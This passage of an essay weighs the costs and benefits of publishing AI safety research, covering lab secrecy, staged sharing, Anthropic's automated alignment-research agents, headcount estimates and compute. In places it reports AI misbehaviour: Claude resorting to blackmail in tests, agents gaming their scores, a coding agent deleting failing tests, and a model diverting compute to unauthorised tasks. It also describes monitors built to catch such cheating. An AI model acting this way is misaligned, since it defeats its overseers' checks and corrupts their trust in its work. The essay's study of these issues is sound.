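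The harm from withholding the research is just as hard to establish. Outside theorists might have found a flaw in the approach before MIRI spent years on it, or they might have had nothing to add. Other researchers may now repeat MIRI's mistakes because they can't read about them. MIRI published work from other programmes during those years, but warned that it didn't represent its research as a whole. Publishing the secret results would settle some of these questions, but it would also end whatever protection the policy gave. A reviewer from outside MIRI could examine the results in confidence, but readers would have to trust the reviewer.

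Connor Leahy later co-founded Conjecture, which adopted an internal infohazard policy in 2022. The policy sorts projects into secret, private and public, and restricts who may learn about the secret and private ones. Outsiders can't check the benefit of this policy either.

### Safety research inside frontier developers

The large AI companies have more research to withhold than MIRI or Conjecture, and more reasons to withhold it. *On closed door AI safety research* gathers accounts from current and former staff. It also cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had begun holding "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months before publication. According to the report, researchers also had to convince several colleagues before they could publish. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become especially cautious about papers that could help competitors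 or make its Gemini models look worse than rival models.

Accounts differ on how much of its safety research OpenAI published. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that many people there worked on safety, mostly on practical risks such as hate speech and biological weapons, and that most of this work was unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher at the company, said it published most of its research on existential risk. Both accounts can be right because they concern different research. But Steven Adler, who had left OpenAI, remembered resistance to several projects that would have drawn attention to existential risk, and Gao acknowledged that he might be unusually willing to ignore such pressure. A former policy researcher said approval had become harder to get over the years, particularly for papers that described a problem without solving it.

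A prominent Anthropic employee said in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even if this hurt it commercially, though it did not publish everything. Another leading researcher there said much the same in 2025, adding that teams weigh a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it. All these accounts come from a few people, several of them anonymous. They show that companies keep some safety research private, but not how much or what effect this has.

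A commenter on the post guessed that companies don't want to publish scalable oversight research by default because it is so useful for capabilities, and believed it makes up a large part of their safety work. The guess is plausible, because a method for judging answers that people can't easily check also gives developers a better reward for training models on hard problems. But the commenter had no inside evidence, and OpenAI did publish its work on process supervision, which serves a similar purpose and improved mathematics scores.

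Even if the guess is right, a company might withhold a method either to avoid speeding up AI or to keep the improvement for itself. What it does with the method afterwards helps to show which. A company that hides a training method and uses it in its next model has denied the gain to competitors but has still advanced capabilities. The reported terms of DeepMind's embargo also fit a commercial motive better. Six months is long enough to release a product first, whereas a company worried about dangerous capabilities would presumably vary the delay according to what each paper contained.

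Fear of bad publicity is a separate reason to withhold research, and it applies even to papers that may have no use for capabilities. One commenter complained that Anthropic received hostile press coverage for reporting that its model Claude could resort to blackmail in tests, although few other companies published such research. Another thought the criticism was fair because they had understood Anthropic to be advertising Claude's tendency to report wrongdoers as a feature. The post's author replied that Anthropic itself had described that behaviour as going to "concerning extremes". A company that expects this kind of argument has a reason to leave embarrassing findings unpublished, even though withholding them does not slow anyone's progress toward dangerous capabilities.

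Much work probably goes unpublished for reasons other than strategy. Writing a good paper takes weeks that a team could spend on the next model, and small engineering improvements may not seem worth a paper. Some researchers also worry that models will learn to misbehave from published descriptions of misbehaving AI.

Commercial secrecy can nevertheless have some of the effects a cautious researcher would want. One commenter pointed out that customers have little reason to choose a supplier because it reduces the risk of human extinction, since everyone shares that risk whichever product they buy. Companies would therefore gain more from hiding research that prevents everyday failures, such as a model cheating on the tests meant to check its code. This research also helps other companies' products the most, so hiding it slows competitors, though it leaves their models less reliable. The post's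 author replied that the two kinds of safety are hard to separate. For instance, a model that diverts computing power to unauthorised tasks worries both paying customers and people who fear losing control of AI.

### What secrecy costs safety research

If four companies each assign five people for a year to the same safety problem and don't publish their work, they spend 20 person-years on it. If they published, one team might solve the problem in five person-years, and the others could check its answer or move on. The actual waste is smaller than this example suggests, because staff at different companies talk to one another and independent teams sometimes find different solutions, but nobody has measured it for AI safety.

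The self-driving car industry gives some idea of how it arises. The post cites a 2025 study in which Sandhaus and co-workers interviewed people in the industry and found that companies treated safety knowledge as a competitive edge. One interviewee described many cars driving around the San Francisco Bay Area to collect the same data. AI companies have similar incentives but, unlike them, a car company must show that its vehicles are safe before putting them into service.

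When companies withhold research, university researchers and non-profits have to guess what the companies are working on. They may spend a year on a problem that a company has already solved, or neglect an important one because they assume a company is dealing with it. Only a company's own staff can check its unpublished methods for errors, so outsiders have no chance to notice a flaw in the method it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release.

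The most serious harm would occur if one company released a dangerous model that another company knew how to make safe. Some people see a partial benefit in withholding safety research, because companies that can't borrow safety methods have to build their own safety teams, which then understand the methods better and use resources that could have gone into capabilities. This depends on companies hiring those teams, which a careless company can decline to do if there is no law or pressure from customers. Another suggested benefit is that visible failures, such as the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI calling itself "MechaHitler" in 2025, strengthen the case for regulation, though this works only while the failures are minor enough to learn from.

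### Sharing with some people and not others

Researchers can often publish the part of a result that helps safety and withhold the rest. Shevlane and Dafoe list several levels of disclosure, from the basic insight, through detailed results, code and data, to trained networks and easy-to-use tools. For example, a paper could report that a common safety method fails but leave out the tools that exploit the failure. Withholding part of the result is harder for a training method, because a description that lets others check the method usually lets them use it too.

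Another option is to share everything with a few trusted people, as OpenAI did with its four partners. Solaiman and colleagues note that each additional partner increases the risk of a leak. If every partner independently has a 2 per cent chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 8 per cent with four partners and 64 per cent with 50. A leak can cut a staged release short. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion to the public through a hosted service, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

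OpenAI found that negotiating a separate agreement with each partner would be hard to scale. Solaiman and colleagues suggest checking researchers once and then giving them access to several models on the same terms, as some genetics databases do. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral board to choose who gets early access, because researchers who depend on the developer's goodwill may hesitate to report anything unflattering. These proposals concern trained models, but a board could also decide who reads an unpublished paper.

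Companies can also share results with one another through an intermediary. In 2023 several of them set up an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, partly for this purpose. In March 2025 the Forum announced that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying advances in capabilities, including a model's ability to act on its own.

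This agreement could reduce some duplication while keeping sensitive details from the public. But the published description does not appear to commit the companies to sharing ways of making models safer, which is the research at issue here. The full text isn't public, so outsiders can't tell how binding the agreement is. One commenter on the post asked how many staff the Forum had, whom they answered to and what its workshops had achieved, since some industry bodies have real power and others exist mainly for publicity. Sharing a dangerous method only within the Forum keeps it from everyone except the leading developers, but they are the companies best able to turn it into capabilities. The arrangement therefore suits warnings about misuse better than training techniques.

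In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) examined which safety research rival countries could share with the least risk. They considered whether cooperation could advance a rival's capabilities, reveal sensitive information or create opportunities to sabotage jointly built systems. They thought two areas seemed particularly suitable: research on protocols, and research on verification, which would let countries check one another's claims about AI. Companies could sort their own research similarly and publish results from the low-risk areas immediately, without case-by-case review.

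Governments could change the incentives as well. *On closed door AI safety research* suggests tax relief for companies that lose money by publishing useful safety research, and confidential audits to find out what companies are withholding. It also considers a legal duty to publish, though a company might respond by relabeling its safety research as capabilities research or doing less of it.

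## Publishing methods for automated alignment research

A safety paper usually describes one method or finding. In August 2026, members of Anthropic's fellowship programme and their colleagues released software that looks for methods by itself. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) describes AI agents that train unwanted behaviour out of small language models without a person choosing the methods. Someone could also direct such agents to raise a different score, such as one for mathematics.

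### How the agents work

Each run deals with one alignment failure. Four agents first search the literature and write notes on existing methods. Five more agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then spend up to 48 hours looking for a fix. In each round, an agent reads the notes and the other agents' results, chooses a method and writes a short paper explaining it. A monitor checks the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying a stronger model's answers or training on benchmark questions. The agent then trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and a separate program scores the result.

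The ten failures are sycophancy, complying with jailbreaks, obeying instructions hidden in a document, power seeking, deception, making claims that a source doesn't support, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking, and concealing uncertainty. The target models had 2 to 7 billion parameters.

For each failure, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, the retitled version of the paper, used three to five public benchmarks. On each one they calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the training had covered:

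share of gap closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that scored 0.6 before training and 0.8 afterwards has closed half the gap to a score of 1. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares across benchmarks, which a single low share pulls down more than it does the ordinary average. For example, a method that closes 80, 80 and 10 per cent of the gap on three benchmarks has a geometric mean of 40 per cent and an ordinary average of 57 per cent.

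This discourages methods that work on only one test. When a team of agents had a single benchmark for hidden instructions, its best method closed 71 per cent of the gap on that benchmark. On two similar benchmarks, the same method closed 2 per cent of the gap on one and did worse than the untrained model on the other.

In the main runs, the top method for each failure also improved the score on a benchmark the agents never saw. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and nearly always reduced the bad behaviour in simulated conversations. Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure.

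### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. They averaged 2.5 years of experience and could spend up to eight hours on each idea. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the processors used for training, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

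The contest favoured the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of its lead was luck. The size of the lead depends heavily on which results are compared. In Anthropic's figures for deception, the agents closed 82 per cent of the gap in one run, while six researchers' proposals closed 20 per cent on average. But according to Anthropic, the agents' best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human proposal. Both methods trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives to a neutral question.

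Starting from human ideas did not help the agents either. Thirty runs that began with a researcher's proposal did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction.

### Anthropic's caveats

The paper's appendix shows that scores for following instructions fell for all ten fixes, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, although Anthropic's summary says that the fixes did not degrade capabilities. The capability check rejected a fix only if a score fell by more than chance could explain, and it used so few questions that a drop of about 11 points could pass. The retitled version therefore claims only that the fixes "largely" preserve capability.

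Anthropic also warns that some failures are too rare or too new to have benchmarks, and that nobody tested whether the improvements persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The agents sometimes cheated, for example by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, and none of the 39 became a reported method.

In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. In 60 hours, using about 2,400 examples, it closed 65 per cent of the safety gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. The trial covered only the ten measured failures. If the result holds more widely, a developer could finish this part of alignment training sooner and might then release its models sooner.

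### What Anthropic released

Anthropic open-sourced the agent software so that others could build on it and align their own models. The paper links to the code and benchmarks. Its appendices include the template for briefing the agents, the instructions for starting from a human idea, an abridged prompt for the cheating monitor and two complete method proposals.

Neither the paper nor Anthropic's summary discusses whether releasing the software could speed up capabilities. The paper does discuss risks of the research itself. Agents might miss failures that nobody measures, manipulate their own evaluations, or make slow progress on failures that appear only over days of work.

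Anthropic had released similar tools earlier in the year. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) released the code for an agent that fine-tunes models to reduce failures such as sycophancy and political bias. In April, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) released data sets, baseline methods and a sandbox in which agents work on a harder problem. The agents' starting prompts are also public, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

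The April problem was to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements, as people may one day have to supervise systems smarter than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than the weaker one, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two researchers spent seven days on existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents reached 0.97 in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

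A solution to this problem, like other work on scalable oversight, could also help capabilities, because developers could train models on cheap labels where correct answers are expensive. The agents' best method, found on chat data, also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming. But Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system and found a gain of only half a point, which could have been chance.

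### From one technique to a search for techniques

A published training technique gives its readers a one-time improvement that others later match. Published software that finds such techniques could speed up all of its users' later progress. The software also improves without further publications, because users can replace the model it runs on, such as Claude Opus 4.8, with a stronger one when it becomes available. An estimate of the software's effect made at release could therefore soon be too low.

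Redirecting the agents to capabilities research would take few changes. The software already runs three capability tests on every trained model: MMLU for broad knowledge, GSM8K for school mathematics and IFEval for following instructions. A developer could tell the agents to raise those scores and use the safety benchmarks to reject methods that lower the safety scores. The table lists the main parts, with a rough judgement of what a frontier developer would gain from each.

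| Part | Change needed for capabilities research | Value to a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Literature notes | Search for papers on reasoning or efficiency | Small, because its own agents can search too |
| Cycle of proposing, training and scoring | Almost none | Small, because public versions already exist |
| Shared forum and leaderboard | None | Some, if it has not tested how agents should share results |
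| Benchmarks | Replace them with capability tests | Very small, because it has its own |
| Monitor and hidden tests | New rules for the new task | Some, because the papers describe how agents cheat |
| Model that runs the agents | None | None, because it has its own models |

Anyone who wants agents to do capabilities research can already find examples. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several. In PostTrainBench, agents try to improve small models' question-answering scores. In Andrej Karpathy's Autoresearch, an agent repeatedly edits a small model's training code to improve a fixed measure. Prime Intellect, an AI company, reports that its agents beat the human speed record for training a small language model. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that its GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks.

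The counterfactual lag for the basic idea is therefore probably close to zero at a frontier developer, but practical lessons could save some time. Wen and colleagues found that agents did better with different starting points and without a fixed workflow. They also report cheating that none of them had predicted, such as changing one answer at a time and watching the score to find the correct label. A company that uses agents for capabilities research needs to prevent this cheating as much as a safety team does.

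Smaller groups gain more from the software itself. At $4 an hour each, five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, plus the cost of processors for training. A university group could afford that, and would save the weeks needed to build a reliable evaluator. But it would still need a company's permission to use a strong model, and its results on small models might not carry over to large ones.

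The releases could also help people train better research agents. The April sandbox scores each attempt automatically, so a developer could use it for reinforcement learning, as with the coding benchmarks described earlier. Wen and colleagues suggest training future agents on the current agents' logs, because the logs include failed experiments, which people rarely publish. Such training would teach agents to run machine learning experiments, a skill as useful for capabilities as for safety.

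### Fixing reward hacking

Some of the ten failures also make a model less useful, and reward hacking is the clearest example. Suppose a customer asks a coding agent to repair a program, and the agent deletes the failing test. The remaining tests pass, but the program is still broken. If training removes this behavior, the customer gets either a repaired program or an honest report that the repair failed. The same change also improves safety, because it makes a more powerful agent less likely to tamper with the tests meant to keep it under control.

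The fix could also make later training more effective. Reinforcement learning on final answers, as in R1-Zero, strengthens whatever the model did in its successful attempts. If the model cheated in three of four successful attempts, three quarters of the reinforcement goes to cheating. If it didn't cheat, the same computing power would go toward learning to solve problems. The fix might also let developers train for longer on rewards that are easy to exploit, such as the preference reward that DeepSeek used only briefly for R1.

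Chen and colleagues did not test either benefit. They worked on a model with 2 billion parameters, and their benchmarks included tasks that reveal how an answer will be scored and tasks that let the model tamper with its own marking criteria. The winning fix lowered the model's score on school mathematics by 10 points, though this could have been due to chance. Testing general capabilities before and after the fix would therefore have shown no externality. The gain would appear later, in customers' trust or in the next round of training, and only if the fix survives that training.

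Other safety gains make a model less useful. In a week-long run on a model with 32 billion parameters, agents tried to fix ten failures at once. The best version that passed every check scored about 22 on the combined safety measure. Another version scored 48, but the software rejected it for refusing too many harmless requests. Competitors have little commercial reason to copy a method with that side effect, so publishing it would probably advance capabilities less than publishing a good fix for reward hacking.

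### Research that agents still do badly

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on a Claude model, extra money for processors and full access to the web. They had to write a paper good enough for the conference, and the researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results.

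The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents tested good ideas on small or artificial data sets and treated the weak negative results as findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When automated reviewers criticised the design of the research, the agents mostly added caveats and carried on. They left more than half of the $3,000 unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with different software, GPT-5.6 Sol made nearly all the same mistakes.

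Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers with newer models, including Claude Opus 5. For now, their results fit those of Chen and colleagues. Agents do well when they can try many methods and a program can measure which works best, but badly when they have to decide what would answer the question.

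These limits reduce the effect of releasing the software, but they may reduce its benefit to safety more than its benefit to capabilities. Developers can automatically measure training speed or success at programming. Alignment has more problems that can't be scored this way, as Anthropic acknowledges. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that agents' research on these problems could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. A developer could then be wrongly confident that its next model is safe. Chen and colleagues themselves expect automated alignment could improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

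### Agents that read and test papers

AI agents weaken the argument that publishing an idea makes little difference because developers already have too many untested ones, at least when the idea works on small models. The literature agents in Chen and colleagues' software turn each paper into a recipe with ordered steps and settings. Another agent can then write code for the recipe and use it to train a small model in about half an hour. The software can therefore test a paper's idea even if no researcher has noticed the paper or thought it promising.

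The agents relied heavily on published work. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their proposals involved training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on a technique published in 2023. In runs without internet access, agents with literature notes closed 29.4 per cent of the gap on sycophancy, compared with 20.7 per cent for agents without them. But Chen and colleagues did only one run with notes and one without, and repeated runs of a single setup varied by more than this difference.

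There is no known measurement of how much AI readers shorten the time between publication and use. Chen and colleagues did not study this, and a quick test on a small model takes up only part of that time. The disappointing trial with Claude Sonnet 4 shows that a developer still has to find out whether the method works on its largest models.

Faster reading does not necessarily make publication more harmful, because agents may also rediscover unpublished methods sooner. The counterfactual lag therefore depends on both discovery and adoption:

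counterfactual lag = time to get the result without the paper − time to put the paper to use

Suppose a developer would need 12 months to discover a method itself and six months to adopt it from a paper, so publication saves six months. If AI agents cut only the adoption time, to one month, publication saves 11 months. If they also cut discovery to three months, publication saves only two. Agents probably speed up discovery most for methods they can find by trial and error, guided by a score. For an idea that requires a new way of looking at a problem, they may speed up adoption much more than discovery, so publishing it could save more time than it would have without agents.

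## How talent, compute and access to frontier models change the effect

The cases so far differ in how a result reached its users and how soon those users would have had it anyway. The lags in the table are rough judgements based on the evidence above, except for GPT-2, where they come from release dates.

| Case | Route to faster capabilities | Who could use the result | Likely counterfactual lag | Strength of evidence |
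|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Better products, more investment, and a training method to copy | Any developer that could pay raters | Months for a rich company after ChatGPT, perhaps longer for academic and open groups | Good on adoption, weak on timing |
| AI feedback | Cheaper training data | Developers with a model good enough to judge | A few months | Good on adoption, weak on timing |
| Process supervision | A training method and released labels | Developers and universities working on reasoning | Some months to a year | Moderate, since others built on it but DeepSeek dropped it |
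| Induction heads | A reason to test new network designs for recall | Researchers looking for alternatives to the Transformer | Some months for H3, less for Mamba | Good that it was a motive, weak on how much it mattered |
| SWE-bench Verified | A target for training | Developers of coding models | Short, because the original benchmark was public | Weak |
| METR's time horizons | Attention from investors | Investors and AI companies | Unknown | Weak |
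| GPT-2's weights | Use of a finished model | Students and small groups | About six months, and close to zero for the richest developers | Strong |
| Software for automated alignment research | Reusable research agents | Small groups with access to a strong model | Close to zero for frontier developers, weeks for small groups | Weak, because the release is recent |

The developers with the most staff and computing power usually had the least to gain from a published result, because they could have produced it themselves. How much a new paper speeds up capabilities therefore depends on how many people are already looking for the same result, whether they have the computing power to test it, and whether the paper's findings hold for the best models.

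### The headcount argument

Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, made the headcount argument in reply to Tamsin Leake's call to stop publishing. He estimated that more than ten times as many people were working to improve capabilities as safety, and assumed for simplicity that both groups were equally good at research. If every safety researcher switched to full-time capabilities work, capabilities research would speed up by less than 10 per cent. The side effects of their safety papers should be smaller still. But if stopping publication made these researchers work half as fast, safety research would slow by 50 per cent.

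The 50 per cent is an assumption, but the argument also works with a much lower figure. Suppose publication makes capabilities progress 10 per cent faster, the most that Greenblatt's reasoning allows, and dangerous systems will arrive in ten years. Without publication they would arrive in 11. If secrecy slows safety research by a fraction s, the amount finished by then, in years of work at the open pace, is:

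safety work done = 11 × (1 − s)

If secrecy slows research by half (s = 0.5), researchers finish 5.5 years of work instead of 10. Secrecy breaks even when it slows research by about 9 per cent. If publication speeds up capabilities by only 1 per cent, the break-even point falls to about 1 per cent, and almost any obstacle to sharing results would slow research by more than that. The calculation leaves out lawmakers and others who could also use the extra time that secrecy provides.

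Earlier in the same discussion, Leake said that safety researchers need only reasonably good ideas, not unusually good ones, for secrecy to be worthwhile. That could be true if secrecy does little harm to safety research, and Leake did want trusted researchers to keep sharing ideas privately. Much of the disagreement is therefore about s, which nobody has measured.

Another participant objected to arguing from multipliers and percentages at all, because this can ignore what people already know about a particular situation. Greenblatt allowed that safety researchers could speed up AI substantially if their advances raised profits and capabilities more than research aimed directly at those goals, and if nobody else would soon have made the same advances. He doubted that this happens. He thought it plausible that people worried about safety had sped up AI a good deal, but by working on capabilities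 directly.

### Counting researchers and papers

A count from September 2025 found about 600 people in full-time technical safety work, twice as many as in 2022, and another 500 in policy and other non-technical work. The count covers organisations known for safety, so it misses many academics. It also lists 10 technical staff at one research centre where a member thought there were 18. There is no matching count of capabilities researchers. A participant in the debate about ChatGPT had assumed an AI workforce of 100,000 to 200,000, which would be well over 100 AI workers for each technical safety worker, but that figure probably includes many people who build applications rather than advance the best models.

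Papers are easier to count. One project used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine learning conferences, based on their titles and abstracts. It classed 9 papers as AI safety in 2019, or 0.3 per cent of that year's total. In 2026, excluding NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place, it classed 999 out of 11,979 as AI safety, or 8.3 per cent. The 2026 figures give about 11 other papers for each safety paper, close to Greenblatt's ratio. But the other papers include work on fairness and on explaining models' decisions, so the ratio of capabilities papers to safety papers is lower than 11 to one.

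A broader definition of safety lowers the ratio further. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities. They classed 1,178 as safety or reliability research, so there were about seven other papers for each of these. Their definition includes research on bias and on products already in use, and treats RLHF and AI feedback as alignment.

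If paper counts reflect the number of researchers in each field, moving everyone from safety to capabilities would add about 9 per cent to the capabilities workforce on the first count and 14 per cent on the second. Greenblatt's limit of 10 per cent is therefore roughly right for now, but it will rise if the safety share keeps growing. Paper counts may overstate that share, because frontier developers keep much of their capabilities research private.

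The conference data also suggests that most safety papers would still appear if known safety organisations and everyone they fund agreed to stop publishing. The project looked for links to known safety organisations and funders in 954 of the safety papers from 2026, and found them in only 150. It probably missed some, but most of the growth in safety papers comes from researchers outside those organisations.

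### RLHF and the few results that matter most

The headcount argument treats every researcher as average, and RLHF is the case most likely to be an exception. Suppose 20 people worked on RLHF for four years in a field of 10,000 equally productive researchers. They would have added 0.2 per cent to the field's effort and brought progress forward by about three days. That is close to Paul Christiano's guess about his own work, but Oliver Habryka's figures imply at least four weeks for RLHF, roughly ten times as much. If Habryka's figures are right, this small group had far more effect than its size suggests.

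A few results can account for much of the progress in a field. Suppose ten results will produce most of the next decade's gains in capabilities, and each has an 8 per cent chance of coming from safety research, in line with its share of papers. The probability that at least one does is:

1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 0.57

If a safety paper is only a tenth as likely as other papers to contain such a result, the probability falls to about 8 per cent. The headcount argument gives the right average in both cases, but most of the expected harm comes from a small chance of a large effect.

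This is a stronger argument for screening individual papers than for general secrecy. Researchers who withhold one paper in a hundred lose little of the benefit of open publication, provided they pick the right one. The induction-head paper showed how hard it can be to pick correctly. RLHF would have been easier to identify because its developers reported that customers preferred the resulting models.

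### People who leave safety for capabilities

Safety papers also draw people into AI, some of whom later work on capabilities. The best career data comes from MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors. In 2024 it surveyed participants from its first four rounds, and 72 replied. Of these, 78 per cent were working on alignment, either in a job or independently, and one person (1.4 per cent) reported working on capabilities. Two more people reported capabilities work but replied too late for the main analysis. Including them would raise the figure to 4.1 per cent, though MATS considers that figure misleading because it leaves out other late replies.

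More than half of the alumni didn't answer, and those who had left safety for capabilities had less reason to respond. MATS later reported a similar pattern among its 446 fellows, with about 80 per cent of alumni working in AI safety or security. An outside review of more than 600 people from nine fellowships, including MATS, estimated that about 30, or 4.5 per cent, worked at frontier developers and were not explicitly on safety teams. The reviewer classified people quickly and by eye.

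Greenblatt's ratio implies that, for 600 technical safety researchers, at least 6,000 people work on capabilities. Thirty more would increase that workforce by at most 0.5 per cent. The increase due to safety programmes is smaller, because some of the 30 would have joined a frontier developer anyway, and people also move from capabilities to safety. One person in the MATS survey had left a job as a machine learning engineer to join the programme.

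As with papers, a few people could matter much more than the average. In 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who had all worked at Epoch AI, founded Mechanize. The company builds simulated workplaces, benchmarks and training data, and aims to automate the whole economy. Developers can use such simulations for reinforcement learning, so its products contribute directly to capabilities.

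People disagreed over whether the founding of Mechanize by former Epoch staff was a case of safety work leading to capabilities. Epoch had received money from funders concerned about AI risk, and safety researchers relied on its data. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, said that he had started Epoch to gather evidence about AI and its risks, and had become more sceptical of the risks as he learned more. But others had never considered Epoch a safety organisation, and the founders of Mechanize had doubted the usual arguments about AI risk for some time. Working at Epoch probably gave them useful knowledge and contacts. Nobody knows whether they would have started a similar company without that experience, or how much Mechanize has sped up its customers' work.

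Publication is only a small part of this route. A student may first read about AI safety in a paper, but a mentor, a stipend and a job offer probably have more influence on where that student works five years later, so keeping a technical result secret would make little difference.

### When computing power is scarcer than ideas

A new idea helps a developer little if it already has more ideas than it can test. Suppose a company has 1,000 proposals and enough computing power to test 100 of them properly each year. If it tests an idea from a safety paper, it has to drop one of those 100. The paper then speeds up the company only to the extent that its idea is more useful than the one it displaced.

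Scarce compute also weakens the effect of adding researchers. Greenblatt's figure of just under 10 per cent assumes that 10 per cent more researchers produce 10 per cent more progress. The gain is smaller if they all have to share the same processors, which is one reason Christiano had guessed 3 per cent for a similar increase in researchers.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, investigated which ideas had made pretraining more efficient. They measured each one by its compute-equivalent gain. If the new method needs a third of the compute to match the old one, the gain is 3. In general, the gain f(C) is the number for which:

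performance of the new method with compute C / f(C) = performance of the old method with compute C

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the ideas introduced between 2012 and 2023 gave a combined 22,000-fold gain. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without some of these improvements, and most gave less than a twofold gain individually. Together, the improvements they tested gave a 7.9-fold gain over an LSTM, the kind of network that preceded the Transformer, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold. Multiplying the gains claimed in separate papers can therefore exaggerate what a developer gains from using them all.

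The move from LSTMs to Transformers was different because its advantage grew with scale. In the experiments it rose from about 8 for weaker models to 29 for stronger ones. Extrapolated to the amount of compute typical of notable models in 2023, the gain from adopting an early form of the Transformer was 352. The other idea whose value grew was DeepMind's 2022 finding that developers should increase the amount of training text in step with the size of the model. It added a factor of 3.7, and everything else added 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. Measured in logarithms, so that successive gains add up, the first two account for this share:

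(log 352 + log 3.7) / log 3,360 ≈ 0.88

Neither idea came from safety research. If two ideas produced most of the gain in a decade, the typical safety paper probably contributed almost nothing to pretraining. The result also suggests that early experiments are a poor guide, because an idea whose advantage grows with scale can look modest in a small model. Neither the researcher who publishes it nor most readers will then recognise its value. A developer that can afford large experiments is more likely to notice it and gains more from using it.

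These conclusions depend on a long extrapolation. The models in the experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, and the exact gains are sensitive to how quickly LSTMs improve with scale. The study also covers only pretraining efficiency and leaves out reinforcement learning. Gundlach and colleagues point out that instruction tuning and Constitutional AI can make a model more useful without making pretraining more efficient. Their evidence is therefore strongest for ideas like those in the interpretability case and has little bearing on RLHF or AI feedback.

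### Where developers spend their compute

A paper's evidence can be more valuable than its idea, because the evidence saves other developers from running the experiments. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how much developers spend on such work by comparing each company's total R&D compute spending with the cost of training the models it released.

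| Company | Period | Spending on research compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending when they went public. Besides training the models they released, they and OpenAI spent money on experiments, synthetic training data, unreleased models and other research. If a published result let a company avoid 1 per cent of this other work, OpenAI would save about $45 million and Z.ai about $1.9 million.

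A company that follows the leaders should be able to skip many experiments and spend a larger share on final training. MiniMax fits that prediction, but Z.ai doesn't. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for its video models, and without them its share would be about 12 per cent. Three companies are too few to show how much followers save by learning from others.

Besides reading papers, followers hear rumours, study how a rival's model behaves, or train on its answers. Sometimes engineers can tell where to look just from hearing that something works. According to Anthropic, MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. A company that can do this may need papers less, since it can get much of what it wants from the rival's product.

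Safety papers from frontier developers are the most likely to save others from running large experiments. The InstructGPT paper reported results from a model as large as GPT-3, and a competitor could plan its own training with much more confidence after reading it. If an outsider had published the same work on a model a hundred times smaller, the competitor would still have to run the expensive large-scale test itself. Negative results, such as DeepSeek's on process rewards, can also save compute.

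### Ideas that save compute

Scarce compute can also make an idea more valuable. A company that can't buy enough processors will be eager for any method that gets the same result with fewer. According to an estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite, the compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. An idea that halves the compute required is therefore worth about six months of that growth:

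log 2 / log 4.1 ≈ 0.49 years

A gain of 1.5 is equivalent to about three and a half months. These figures measure the full value of the ideas, and publication accounts for only part of it. If a developer would have found the same method three months later, the paper gives it three months of more efficient training. After that, the developer is roughly where it would have been anyway, though the early gain may still help it attract customers or run more experiments.

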